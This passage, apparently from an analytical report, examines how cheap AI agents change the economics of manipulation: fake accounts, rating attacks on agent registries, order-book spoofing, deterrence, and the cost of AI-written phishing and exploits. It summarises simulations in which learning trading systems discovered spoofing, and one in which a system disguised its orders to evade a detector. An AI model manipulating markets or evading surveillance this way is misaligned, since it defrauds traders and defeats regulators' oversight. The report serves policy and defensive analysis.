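Registration had also become largely automatic without capable AI agents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a program that registered accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, using paid services to handle the verification codes and puzzles. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the researchers' automated accounts. An AI agent might avoid suspension on those platforms by behaving more like a person. Accounts that survive longer cost less to use, so this would indirectly lower the price,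 even though the agent's operator would still have to pay for the phone number.

### Where a new identity is free

Blockchain platforms often skip the phone check as well. On Polymarket, a trader can create several wallets under different pseudonyms and easily trade between them. This is called wash trading, and it makes a market look busy without any real risk to the trader. Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, reports that Columbia University researchers found activity consistent with wash trading in 14% of the platform's 1.26 million wallets, or about 176,000. These wallets traded often with one another and seldom with others. On average, wash trading made up an estimated 25% of the platform's volume over three years.

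The wash traders were probably hoping to earn free tokens. Cryptocurrency companies often give these to their most active users, and Polymarket's founder had hinted at issuing one. Wash trading reached about 60% of volume in December 2024, fell to 5% the following May and rose to about 20% by October. Allen Sirolly, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg that wash trading was more likely to peak after rumours about a token, while genuine trading peaked with the news. Polymarket charged no transaction fees at the time, so passing contracts back and forth between two wallets cost almost nothing.

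*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a narrower test and found much less wash trading. Across 600 Polymarket markets, the median share of wash trades was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. The test counted only trades in which a wallet traded with itself, or in which two wallets swapped sides within a few minutes. It would miss anyone who moved contracts around a ring of ten wallets, so its results are a minimum. The median also gives a small market the same weight as a large one, whereas the Columbia figure is a share of all trading. The Columbia paper presents its numbers as estimates, and its method could overcount by treating a few genuine traders who mostly deal with one another as one person.

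AI agents now have reputations that can be manipulated. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents public identities and lets customers rate them, so that an agent can check a stranger before doing business with it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected about 155,000 ratings from Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. An agent's owner or authorised operator may not rate it, but either can do so from a new wallet. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

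The registry doesn't restrict ratings to a fixed scale, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if ratings couldn't exceed 100, the median agent would have needed only one more top rating to reach 90. Either attack therefore costs one transaction fee. The median fee was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

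Xiong and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, using the median rating instead of the average, which would stop a single extreme value from determining the score. But a manipulator could still control the median by adding 1,553 fake ratings to 1,552 honest ones, for about $4 on Base. As long as accounts are nearly free, a better formula only increases how many fake accounts a manipulator needs.

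Manipulators have had little to gain so far. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues point out that $0.70 is 259 times the cost of the attack, but a manipulator would need to attack a great many agents to earn a meaningful sum. AI agents could do that cheaply, though only 3% to 15% of the registered identities, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

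Someone is mass-producing ratings anyway. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from a common source. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Strangers may receive their first coins from the same company, so a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner. But some of the groups rated long lists of agents with identical labels and similar scores, which looks automated. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on the other two blockchains, so the flagged reviewers weren't all praising their own products.

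### Deposits

A deposit raises the price of an account without requiring anyone to give a name. Suppose a platform holds $10 from each new user for 30 days and keeps the money if it catches the account cheating. At an interest rate of 5% a year, an honest user loses about 4 cents. If the platform catches half of the fake accounts, they cost their owners an average of $5 each, about 50 times the price of a British verification code. If it catches only one in a hundred, the average loss is 10 cents, so the deposit achieves little.

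Users whom the platform wrongly accuses also lose their deposits, and many honest users can't spare $10 even for a month. A rich manipulator can, but 1,000 accounts would tie up $10,000, a lot to risk in a market where the most anyone can win is $700.

For an agent that provides a service, a good reputation can work like a deposit, because cheating destroys it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep working honestly or steal some of the money that customers have entrusted to it and start again. Stealing pays if the amount stolen is greater than

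the future income lost with the old reputation + the cost of recovering or starting again + any confiscated deposit.

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose but also brings in more money to steal. Suppose an agent holds $1,000 of its customers' money, and its reputation would bring in $600 more than a new identity could. If a new identity costs 10 cents, the agent gains about $400 by stealing everything. A $500 deposit would make honesty the better choice, but an honest agent would have to lock up that money too. Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits can discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive.

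### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person who has no other such credential. The issuer might check a passport or scan an iris. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same whenever they return. A website can therefore limit each person to one account, but different websites can't link a person's pseudonyms. This would protect privacy better than handing a passport to every platform, although the issuer still has to collect documents or biometric data at the start.

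However, people can rent out their credentials. They already did something similar with phone codes in 2014, listing their own numbers and selling the codes they received for about 20 cents each. A credential would be worth more than a single code, but its price would still depend on what the poorest willing holder would accept. The main improvement is that nobody could use one credential for two accounts on the same website, so faking 10,000 users would require 10,000 real people instead of a few racks of SIM cards.

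Strict identity checks deter casual buyers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues left VKontakte out of their advertising test because its advertisers have to pass a complicated identity check that the government oversees. But such a check also makes it easier for a government to identify account holders, including dissidents, and it excludes people who can't get the right documents. Photo ID rules for SIM cards have milder versions of the same drawbacks, since people without accepted ID may be unable to get a phone number.

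### Registered agent identities

ERC-8004 shows that giving every agent an identity achieves little if one person can have thousands of identities. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet, either by verifying who the principal is or by grouping wallets that share a source of money. They would also require reviewers to show that they paid for a service or completed a task with the agent, or to put down a deposit they would lose if their rating was false. Requiring a payment would raise the cost of each fake review from a transaction fee to the price of the service, though an owner could pay their own agent and get most of the money back.

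Limits of this kind can harm honest users. One account linked to the Nookplot platform received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. It seems to have been registering agents for many customers, but a strict limit on registrations per wallet would have blocked it. Grouping wallets by their source of money could also treat all the customers of one company as a single person. Verifying each principal avoids both mistakes, but it creates a record of who runs which agent and adds a cost that a large company will notice less than a hobbyist will.

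Registration also depends on agents disclosing that they are agents. An unregistered agent can open an ordinary account and pose as a person, so a platform that wanted to enforce registration would have to ask its human users to prove they are human.

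## Spoofing and the risk of being caught

Futures exchanges know who holds each trading account, so a trader there can't hide behind thousands of identities bought for ten cents each. Some traders still manipulated prices there for years by spoofing, which means misleading others with orders they intended to cancel. Software made spoofing almost free, and from 2010 American authorities tried to deter it with heavier penalties. Spoofing manipulates prices rather than outcomes, since a false order for oil doesn't change how much oil there is. But it shows what can happen when deterrence depends mostly on the expected penalty.

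### A decoy in the order book

An order book lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. Each order stays there until somebody accepts it or the trader who placed it cancels it. Traders watch the book for signs of where the price is going, and many offers to sell suggest that it will fall.

Cornerstone Research's *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases* reconstructs a probable example from September 2011. Michael Coscia, who owned the firm Panther Energy Trading, was dealing in Brent oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at an agreed price on a later date. In less than a second, his program apparently did the following:

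1. It placed an order to buy 17 contracts at $115.86 a barrel.
2. It offered to sell 125 contracts at $115.89, then 89 at $115.88 and 5 at $115.87. These offers made a fall look likely, and other traders sold it the 17 contracts at $115.86.
3. It cancelled the large sell orders and offered its 17 contracts at $115.88.
4. It placed large buy orders. Bids rose until somebody paid $115.88, and it cancelled the large orders again.

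One contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a gain of two cents a barrel on 17 contracts comes to $340. The decoys on the selling side were worth about $25 million.

The main risk of spoofing is that somebody accepts a decoy. If another trader had bought the 89 contracts at $115.88 and the price had then risen by two cents, Coscia would have lost $1,780, about five times what he made. But his decoys were seldom accepted. Ripple (2017) wrote for the appeals court in *USA v. Michael Coscia* that Coscia traded on only 0.5% of his large orders on that exchange, compared with about 52% of his small ones.

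Over about ten weeks, Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders, or roughly 9,000 per trading day, and earned him $1.4 million. That is about $3 per large order, which would hardly be worth the effort of placing orders by hand but is enough to make automated orders worthwhile.

People also spoofed by hand. *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025) describes how Smith and Michael Nowak, who traded precious metals at JPMorgan, typed in their own orders. A colleague testified to seeing them spoof at least several times a day, and Smith complained when other traders filled the decoy orders. Traders at a large bank could place orders big enough to move the market, so spoofing was easily worth a few seconds of typing. Software made it worthwhile for much smaller gains.

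Many victims lost little at a time. One trading firm lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds, and another lost $10,000 in an hour. A firm that loses $480 has little reason to investigate, although the exchange's inquiry into Smith began with a complaint from another trader.

### From a ban to prison sentences

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, banned spoofing by name, which it defines as placing an order with "the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts it. Fraud law already covered the practice, and Kirsch upheld the wire fraud conviction of Christopher Jordan, another former JPMorgan trader, for spoofing mostly done before the Act. But Jordan had told the FBI that he didn't think he was doing anything wrong, and an explicit ban makes that belief harder to hold.

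In November 2015, Coscia became the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States. He received three years in prison. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had already fined him £597,993. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) discusses two other early prosecutions. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, was accused of using a spoofing algorithm to cause the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a brief collapse in American share prices. He later pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to recruiting and coordinating overseas traders who placed and cancelled orders for shares.

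In 2018 the CFTC set up a task force for spoofing cases. By about 2020 American regulators had brought more than 40 enforcement actions, according to Cornerstone Research, and British regulators more than five. JPMorgan agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US government bonds. A jury convicted Smith and Nowak two years later.

The CFTC then scaled back enforcement. Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that the agency closed about half of its open enforcement matters and merged nine task forces into two, neither devoted to spoofing. The agency brought 58 new actions of all kinds in 2024, and the pace slowed in 2025. Payne and Newman's *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* (2025) similarly describes a move from more than 50 new actions a year to a "pared-back" caseload. In December the agency also dropped a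 2023 spoofing case against an energy trading firm and its chief executive (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, 2025).

Spoofing cases haven't stopped altogether. The CFTC settled at least one new case in 2025 and another in May 2026. By early 2026, it had not published a total for 2025. The table compares these settlements with earlier sentences.

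| Trader | When the spoofing took place | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Coscia | August to October 2011 | Three years in prison, plus civil penalties |
| Gregg Smith | 2008 to 2016 | Two years in prison and a $50,000 fine, then $200,000 and a three-year trading ban in a civil case |
| Michael Nowak | 2008 to 2016 | A year and a day in prison and a $35,000 fine, then a civil penalty and trading ban |
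| Flatiron Futures Traders and one of its traders | Settled in 2025 | $200,000, and a 12-month trading ban for the trader |
| Head of a bank's interest-rate trading desk | January to September 2019, settled in May 2026 | $200,000 and a one-month trading ban |

The Justice Department announced the prison sentences for Smith and Nowak, and BrokersView reports the later civil orders.

The 2026 settlement imposed a $200,000 penalty (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026) for alleged spoofing on about 50 occasions (Orrick, 2026), or about $4,000 per occasion. If the authorities caught one such trader in ten, the expected fine would be $400 per occasion, only slightly more than Coscia made on 17 oil contracts. The delay weakens the penalty further, because at an interest rate of 5%, a trader who expects to pay $200,000 in seven years needs to set aside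 only about $142,000 today. The trader settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the publicity may well have cost more than the fine.

### Did enforcement reduce spoofing?

The history of prosecutions doesn't show how much spoofing they prevented. More cases can mean more spoofing or better detection, and the recent decline in cases reflects the CFTC's priorities. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers would need order records that identify each trader, and a similar market where enforcement stayed the same. Exchanges and regulators hold such records, but outsiders rarely see them.

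At JPMorgan, Smith and Nowak began spoofing before the 2010 ban and continued until August 2016, nine months after Coscia's conviction. But when the bank's compliance staff warned traders that regulators were looking into spoofing, a colleague heard Smith say, "There goes the business." This suggests that Smith took the investigation seriously. Traders who gave up spoofing after the ban would not appear in a case like this, so we can't tell from it how many did.

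*Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) used complete order records from the Korea Exchange to measure spoofing. The exchange used to display the total quantity of buy and sell orders, and spoofers could inflate these totals with large orders at prices that nobody would accept. Such orders became much rarer after the exchange changed what it displayed. This is evidence that removing the reward for spoofing reduces it, but it provides little evidence about punishment.

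In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on other crimes and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, partly because the extra years are so far away. In Becker's formula, by contrast, doubling the chance of getting caught deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the punishment.

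Most of this evidence comes from street crime, and professional traders may calculate more carefully than burglars. But punishment also came late for Smith and Nowak, whom courts sentenced in 2023, seven years after they had stopped spoofing and 15 years after they had started. If Nagin's conclusion holds for traders, an exchange would deter more spoofing by questioning them within a week of the first suspicious pattern than a court would by adding a year to their sentences.

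### Proving intent

Cancelling an order is usually innocent. Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. The law also allows a "fill-or-kill" order, which cancels itself unless somebody accepts all of it immediately. A spoofer's order can look the same on the screen, so prosecutors have to prove that the trader already meant to cancel it when placing it.

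Coscia had left unusually good evidence. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as anyone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. He replied "That's just how it was programmed" when investigators asked why he had treated large and small orders differently.

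Prosecutors had no program to use as evidence against Smith and Nowak. In 100 episodes that the prosecution selected, other traders accepted 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspected decoys and 79.11% of those in his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. Three former colleagues who admitted to spoofing testified against them, and prosecutors matched chat messages to their trades. Despite this evidence, the jury announced after a week that it was deadlocked. It later convicted both men of spoofing and fraud but acquitted them of conspiracy.

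A pattern like this is persuasive because it repeats. Suppose each of an honest trader's large orders has a 10% chance of finding a buyer, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row find no buyer is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so ten unfilled orders prove nothing. For 100 in a row, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Real orders placed close together aren't independent, so investigators would need more than 100 to be this confident. A spoofer who divided 100 orders among ten accounts would leave each account with an innocent-looking record, unless investigators could link them.

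The same calculation applies to AI agents. Many copies of an agent could spread a trading pattern across accounts, and someone working alone with agents would have no colleagues to testify against them. But the agents' instructions and activity logs could replace the programmer's testimony as evidence. An instruction to "place orders that nobody will accept, then cancel them" would be hard to defend in court.

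Intent should be easier to prove in many cases of outcome manipulation than in spoofing. Few people have an innocent reason to heat an airport thermometer after betting on its reading. Persuasion is closer to spoofing. Intent is harder to prove because an agent that repeatedly asks a journalist to correct an article might be acting for a reader who sincerely believes the article is wrong.

### Trading systems that learn to manipulate

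Coscia asked for decoys, but a system that learns by trial and error might start using them on its own. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those with higher rewards. If the reward is trading profit and manipulation is profitable, nothing in the reward discourages it.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviews earlier simulations in which this happened. In Byrd (2022), a system whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel orders. Wang and Wellman (2020) developed a model that learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as those of an honest market maker. In another experiment, researchers in 2016 gave a system a menu of honest and manipulative actions and studied how costs and penalties affected its choices. This is a weaker test of discovery because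 the researchers supplied the manipulative actions.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies pump-and-dump trading, in which someone buys to push the price up and then sells. The simulated trader has 21 turns and must start and finish with no shares, so it can reliably profit only by moving the price.

The market is designed so that a trader can raise the price with many small purchases and then sell everything at once without lowering it as much. Buying v shares in one turn permanently raises the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1, so an order for 20 shares moves the price only about 1.35 times as far as an order for one, while 20 separate orders for one share move it 20 times as far. Large orders also get a worse price, which limits how much the trader can gain.

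The learning agent received only the time, the price and its own holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it learned to buy for 20 turns and sell everything on the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct formula for the market but had to estimate three numbers in it from past trades. The table shows the average result per round over 1,000 tests, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

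| Volatility (random price movement) | Learning agent, 500 rounds | Conventional method, 500 past trades | Conventional method, 5,000 past trades |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The learning agent made a statistically significant profit at low and intermediate volatility, though even at intermediate volatility the typical variation between rounds was about 15 times the average profit. At high volatility, the only level based on a real stock (Microsoft in April 2018), the average profit was larger, but the results varied so much that they could have been luck.

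The agent's reward may also have steered it toward this strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues used a formula that rewards buying on each turn, while the rules force the agent to sell at the end. When they reversed the sign of the price in the formula, the agent sold first instead. The experiment therefore shows that a learning system can profit from manipulation with little information, but it is weaker evidence that such a system would discover manipulation by itself in a real market. Each of the system's networks had only three layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards, so this kind of manipulation doesn't require a highly capable AI model.

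The simulated market had no regulator. Adding penalties to the training could help, but a system that learns only from experience can't respond to a penalty until it has received one. A 1% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 0.001% chance of a $1 million fine both cost $10 per round on average. Over 500 rounds, a system has a 99% chance of receiving the smaller fine at least once but only a 0.5% chance of receiving the larger one. The likelihood of a fine therefore affects such a system more than its size does, for purely statistical reasons. Designers can avoid this problem by subtracting the expected $10 from the reward in every round, if they recognise the manipulation in advance.

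Byrd trained the system to avoid sequences of actions that resembled known spoofing, and Kurshan and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the behaviour. But a system trained this way could still find a form of spoofing that nobody had included.

### Who would be liable?

The principal is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Milrud's conviction shows that someone who coordinates other traders can be guilty without placing every order personally. American commodities law also makes a firm liable for what its employees and agents do in the course of their work. But software isn't a legal person. If nobody asked for the manipulation, a court would have to find intent in someone who built, approved or kept using the system. A principal who saw that other traders almost never accepted the system's large orders, and left it running, would be easier to convict than one who never checked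 whether they did.

That gives principals an incentive not to look. A duty to supervise trading systems would weaken that incentive, since a firm could then be liable for failing to check. But the CFTC has become more lenient about such failures. Paul, Weiss report that since April 2025, when a firm reports a supervision problem itself, staff pass the case to the enforcement division only if the problem is "material". Material problems include especially serious or prolonged weaknesses and deliberate misconduct by managers.

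Developers are harder to hold liable than traders. Coscia's programmer appeared as a witness, while prosecutors charged the developer of software that Sarao had used but dropped the case in 2019 after the jury failed to reach a verdict. It should be even harder to convict a company whose general-purpose model thousands of customers use for trading than someone who wrote a custom trading tool for a spoofer. The company would face more legal risk if it knew that the model tended to spoof and sold it for trading anyway.

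A broker can place the false orders without knowing it. In a British case against Da Vinci Invest, traders placed orders for contracts that tracked share prices, and their providers' systems automatically placed matching orders for the shares. The FCA identified 1,862 suspicious incidents, which accounted for 97% of the traders' gross profit. The providers could see both the customer and the orders, so they were in a good position to notice the pattern.

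British civil law partly avoids the need to prove intent. According to Cornerstone Research, the FCA only has to show that an order gave a false or misleading impression of the market, whatever the trader intended. This rule could cover manipulation that an AI agent learned without anyone planning it. It also puts honest traders at greater risk, because an unusual but sincere order can mislead people. The law therefore exempts behaviour that has a legitimate reason and follows accepted market practice. A criminal conviction in Britain still requires some proof of intent.

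### Public trades and unknown owners

On a futures exchange, traders can't see who placed an order, but the exchange can. On Polymarket, anyone can search the public record of trades for suspicious bets, but the wallets are pseudonymous, so investigators may still not know whom to charge. Spoofing is harder for the public to find than a suspicious bet, because Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and a cancelled order leaves no trade on the blockchain.

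Investigators can sometimes identify the owner quickly. The soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid faced charges within four months of the last bet, whereas the CFTC took almost seven years to settle its case over Treasury futures. But few people knew about the raid in advance, so there were few suspects. With a thermometer beside a public road, any passer-by could be a suspect. Elections fall in between, since campaigns have many staff and volunteers. Polymarket has investigated dozens of election-related cases, according to NPR.

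The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) shows that outsiders can use public data to flag suspicious wallets. The group examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes and sorted the 12,355 wallets that placed them into four types: 556 potential insiders ("orcas"), 760 bots, 3,278 high-volume "whales" and 7,761 "small fish". It also identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events.

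Being an orca doesn't prove that a wallet's owner had inside information. If each of the 12,355 wallets had made two unrelated bets at a fair price of 5 cents, about 31 would have won both by luck. Some of the 821 wallets that profited from suspected pushes to the Bitcoin price may also have been lucky. A manipulator can also look like an insider, because both buy cheap contracts shortly before an unlikely event. Investigators would need evidence from outside the market to tell whether a trader caused the event or only knew about it in advance.

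Successful bets can also attract imitators. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, militaries and intelligence agencies can too. Copying makes the ringleader harder to identify, since a dozen innocent bettors may place the same bet minutes later.

### Cheaper surveillance and false alarms

AI agents also lower the cost of monitoring a market. Spoofing investigators typically compare the sizes of a trader's buy and sell orders, how long the orders stay open and how many the trader cancels. Software can do this for every account, and an AI agent could then read messages, trace payments and draft a report on each suspicious case.

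Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms when the offence is rare. Suppose an exchange has 100,000 traders, of whom 100 spoof, and a test catches 90% of the spoofers but also flags 1% of the honest traders. It will flag 90 spoofers and 999 honest traders, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. If a person's time costs $100 per alert, reviewing them all costs about $109,000. An AI agent that charged $1 per alert would review them for $1,089.

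Suppose the agent keeps 90% of the real spoofers on the list and clears 95% of the honest traders. That leaves 81 spoofers and about 50 honest traders. An investigator would have much better odds with this list, but freezing all 131 accounts would still be unfair to the honest traders. The exchange could ask for explanations before freezing any accounts, though a spoofer would use the time to withdraw money.

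Spoofers can also adapt to a detector. Wang and Wellman trained their disguised spoofing model against a detector that was learning at the same time. According to Kurshan and colleagues, the model could eventually evade detection only by trading like an honest market maker. If this held in real markets, spoofers would have to give up their profit to stay hidden. But a real exchange that updated its detector once a year, instead of continually as in the simulation, would give spoofers months to exploit its weaknesses.

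Kurshan and colleagues propose placing detectors beside each trading system, across each firm and at the regulator. A detector that sees a whole firm's orders could find a pattern that several agents had divided among themselves, and the regulator's detector could do the same across firms. The researchers haven't tested this design in a working market. It would also require firms to share their trading data, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

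Honest traders may change their behaviour to avoid being flagged for spoofing. Market makers cancel orders constantly because a price that was fair a second ago may no longer be fair. If they left orders open longer to look innocent, they would lose more money to faster traders and would probably respond by offering to trade less or charging more. A strict detector could therefore reduce liquidity as well as spoofing.

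## What AI agents do to the cost and number of attempts

Surveillance is easier when few people try to manipulate outcomes, and few do partly because most attempts wouldn't be worth the effort. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users go unharmed each year even though many would be easy to attack. They answered that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. A criminal who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

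By 2024 an AI system could research a person online and write them a tailored email for about four cents. At that price, some attacks that used to lose money become profitable. Most measurements of this effect come from fraud and hacking, which researchers have studied more closely than AI agents in prediction markets.

### Beyond repeating one action

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost. Spam is scalable, and so is a script that clicks on ads. Spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient, isn't scalable if a person has to study every victim. Most other types of attack aren't scalable either. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who works on one victim at a time needs victims worth much more than average, and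 has to be able to identify them.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will let attackers reach many victims and still study each one. They gave a model the emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron, and it identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. A keyword search would probably have missed this. In another test, a model made a payment on a bank's website in 11 clicks and 7 text entries for about $3, although the real site would have required a second confirmation. When a model's first attempts to control a Facebook test account through a browser failed, it used the error messages to correct its mistakes.

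*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) traces these abilities to planning, memory and access to tools, which let an agent change its approach as it goes. Someone who wanted to manipulate outcomes could use an agent to read the rules of thousands of contracts and find the few that depend on a poorly protected source, which a script can't do and a person would need months to do.

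### The smallest prize worth pursuing

Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and carries an expected penalty of qF. It pays on average only if the prize is larger than

(c + qF) / p

If one attempt in ten works and nobody gets punished, cutting the cost of an attempt from $20 to 5 cents lowers the smallest worthwhile prize from $200 to 50 cents. With an expected penalty of $1 per attempt, the same cut lowers it from $210 to $10.50. Once labour is nearly free, even a small expected penalty becomes the main deterrent against attempts on small prizes.

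*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured costs and success rates with 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities and divided into four groups. The share of recipients who clicked on a link was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the team about 34 minutes per recipient.

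Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate taken from legitimate marketing. The table shows what their figures imply at an American wage of $34.55 an hour, excluding any penalty.

| | Human expert, 30 minutes per email | AI system plus one minute of human time | AI system alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost per email | $17.29 | $0.63 | $0.05 |
| Chance of a payoff | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
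| Smallest worthwhile prize | $1,360 | $50 | $4 |

At an estimated average payoff of $136, the expert loses about $31 an hour after wages, while the AI system with a minute of human help makes about $66.

The comparison is unfair to the experts, however. They sent the same email to all 25 people in their group, because it described a research project broad enough to interest most of them. Half an hour's work divided among 25 recipients costs about 70 cents each, close to the cost of the AI system. The AI system's advantage is mainly with people who have too little in common to receive the same message.

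The click rates may also be too high, since the volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts the share of people who fall for phishing in controlled simulations at 9% to 20%. At 9%, an AI email would bring in about 29 cents on average. That still covers the 5-cent cost of the AI system alone, but not the 63-cent cost when a minute of American labour is included.

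Small prizes are only worth pursuing in large numbers. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their system cost $16,120 in labour to build. Even with labour at Russian wages, it would have to email 10,213 people to recover that cost.

Attackers also waste money on people who yield nothing, as Herley (2012) pointed out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Cheaper attempts let them break even with less accurate targeting. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign needs to be only five times as common.

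### What a task costs

Several recent studies report the cost of a complete task. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine types of AI agent fill in an online survey 40 times each. *Mako* (2026) describes a system that broke into practice websites in 104 security exercises. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives the cost of writing a tailored email.

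| Task | Cost of the AI model or service | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---:|---|
| Writing a tailored phishing email (*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*) | $0.002–0.004 | Sending the email |
| Completing an online survey (Rilla and colleagues) | $0.04–1.81 | Setting up the agent |
| Checking a little-used browser extension for security flaws (Carlini and colleagues) | $1.35 | People's time to check the results |
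| Breaking into a practice website (*Mako*) | $4.61 | The extra difficulty of real websites |

Some of the survey agents ran on the researchers' own computer, with no fee. The slowest took about ten minutes, which would use about 3 cents' worth of electricity on a computer drawing one kilowatt, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is only slightly less than the 4 cents for the cheapest commercial model, so the main attraction of such agents for a manipulator may be that no AI company can monitor them or cut them off.

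In 2025, Carlini and colleagues spent $270 searching 200 extensions for flaws and found three serious ones, or $90 for each. They judged that the search wasn't yet worth the money. Every extension had fewer than 1,000 users, so attacking one would gain little, and the model couldn't confirm by itself that a flaw was usable. A year later, Mako could confirm its own break-ins. It used about ten million tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) per exercise, at an average of 47 cents per million. An agent's cost depends on how long it has to keep trying as well as on the price of the model.

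Low costs haven't yet led to mass abuse of surveys. Rilla and colleagues' survey paid human participants £0.75, so using an agent to complete it for 4 cents would have been profitable. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warned of a severe threat to the whole field. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes the research as showing that AI can rig opinion polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that such warnings overstate the case. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet". Two of the researchers work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants and would suffer if clients stopped trusting those participants, but an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous.

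Earlier researchers attributed the low number of AI respondents in surveys to modest pay, the cost of running agents and the risk of detection. Rilla and colleagues think the cost is no longer much of an obstacle. If they are right, the remaining deterrents are modest pay and the risk of detection. A contract that settled on a poll's result could pay much more.

### Where people are still cheaper

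An AI model that is cheap by American standards may be expensive for a criminal who pays workers almost nothing. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers befriend a victim over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that a language model could take over. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day. But none described a scam that ran without people. Insiders named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

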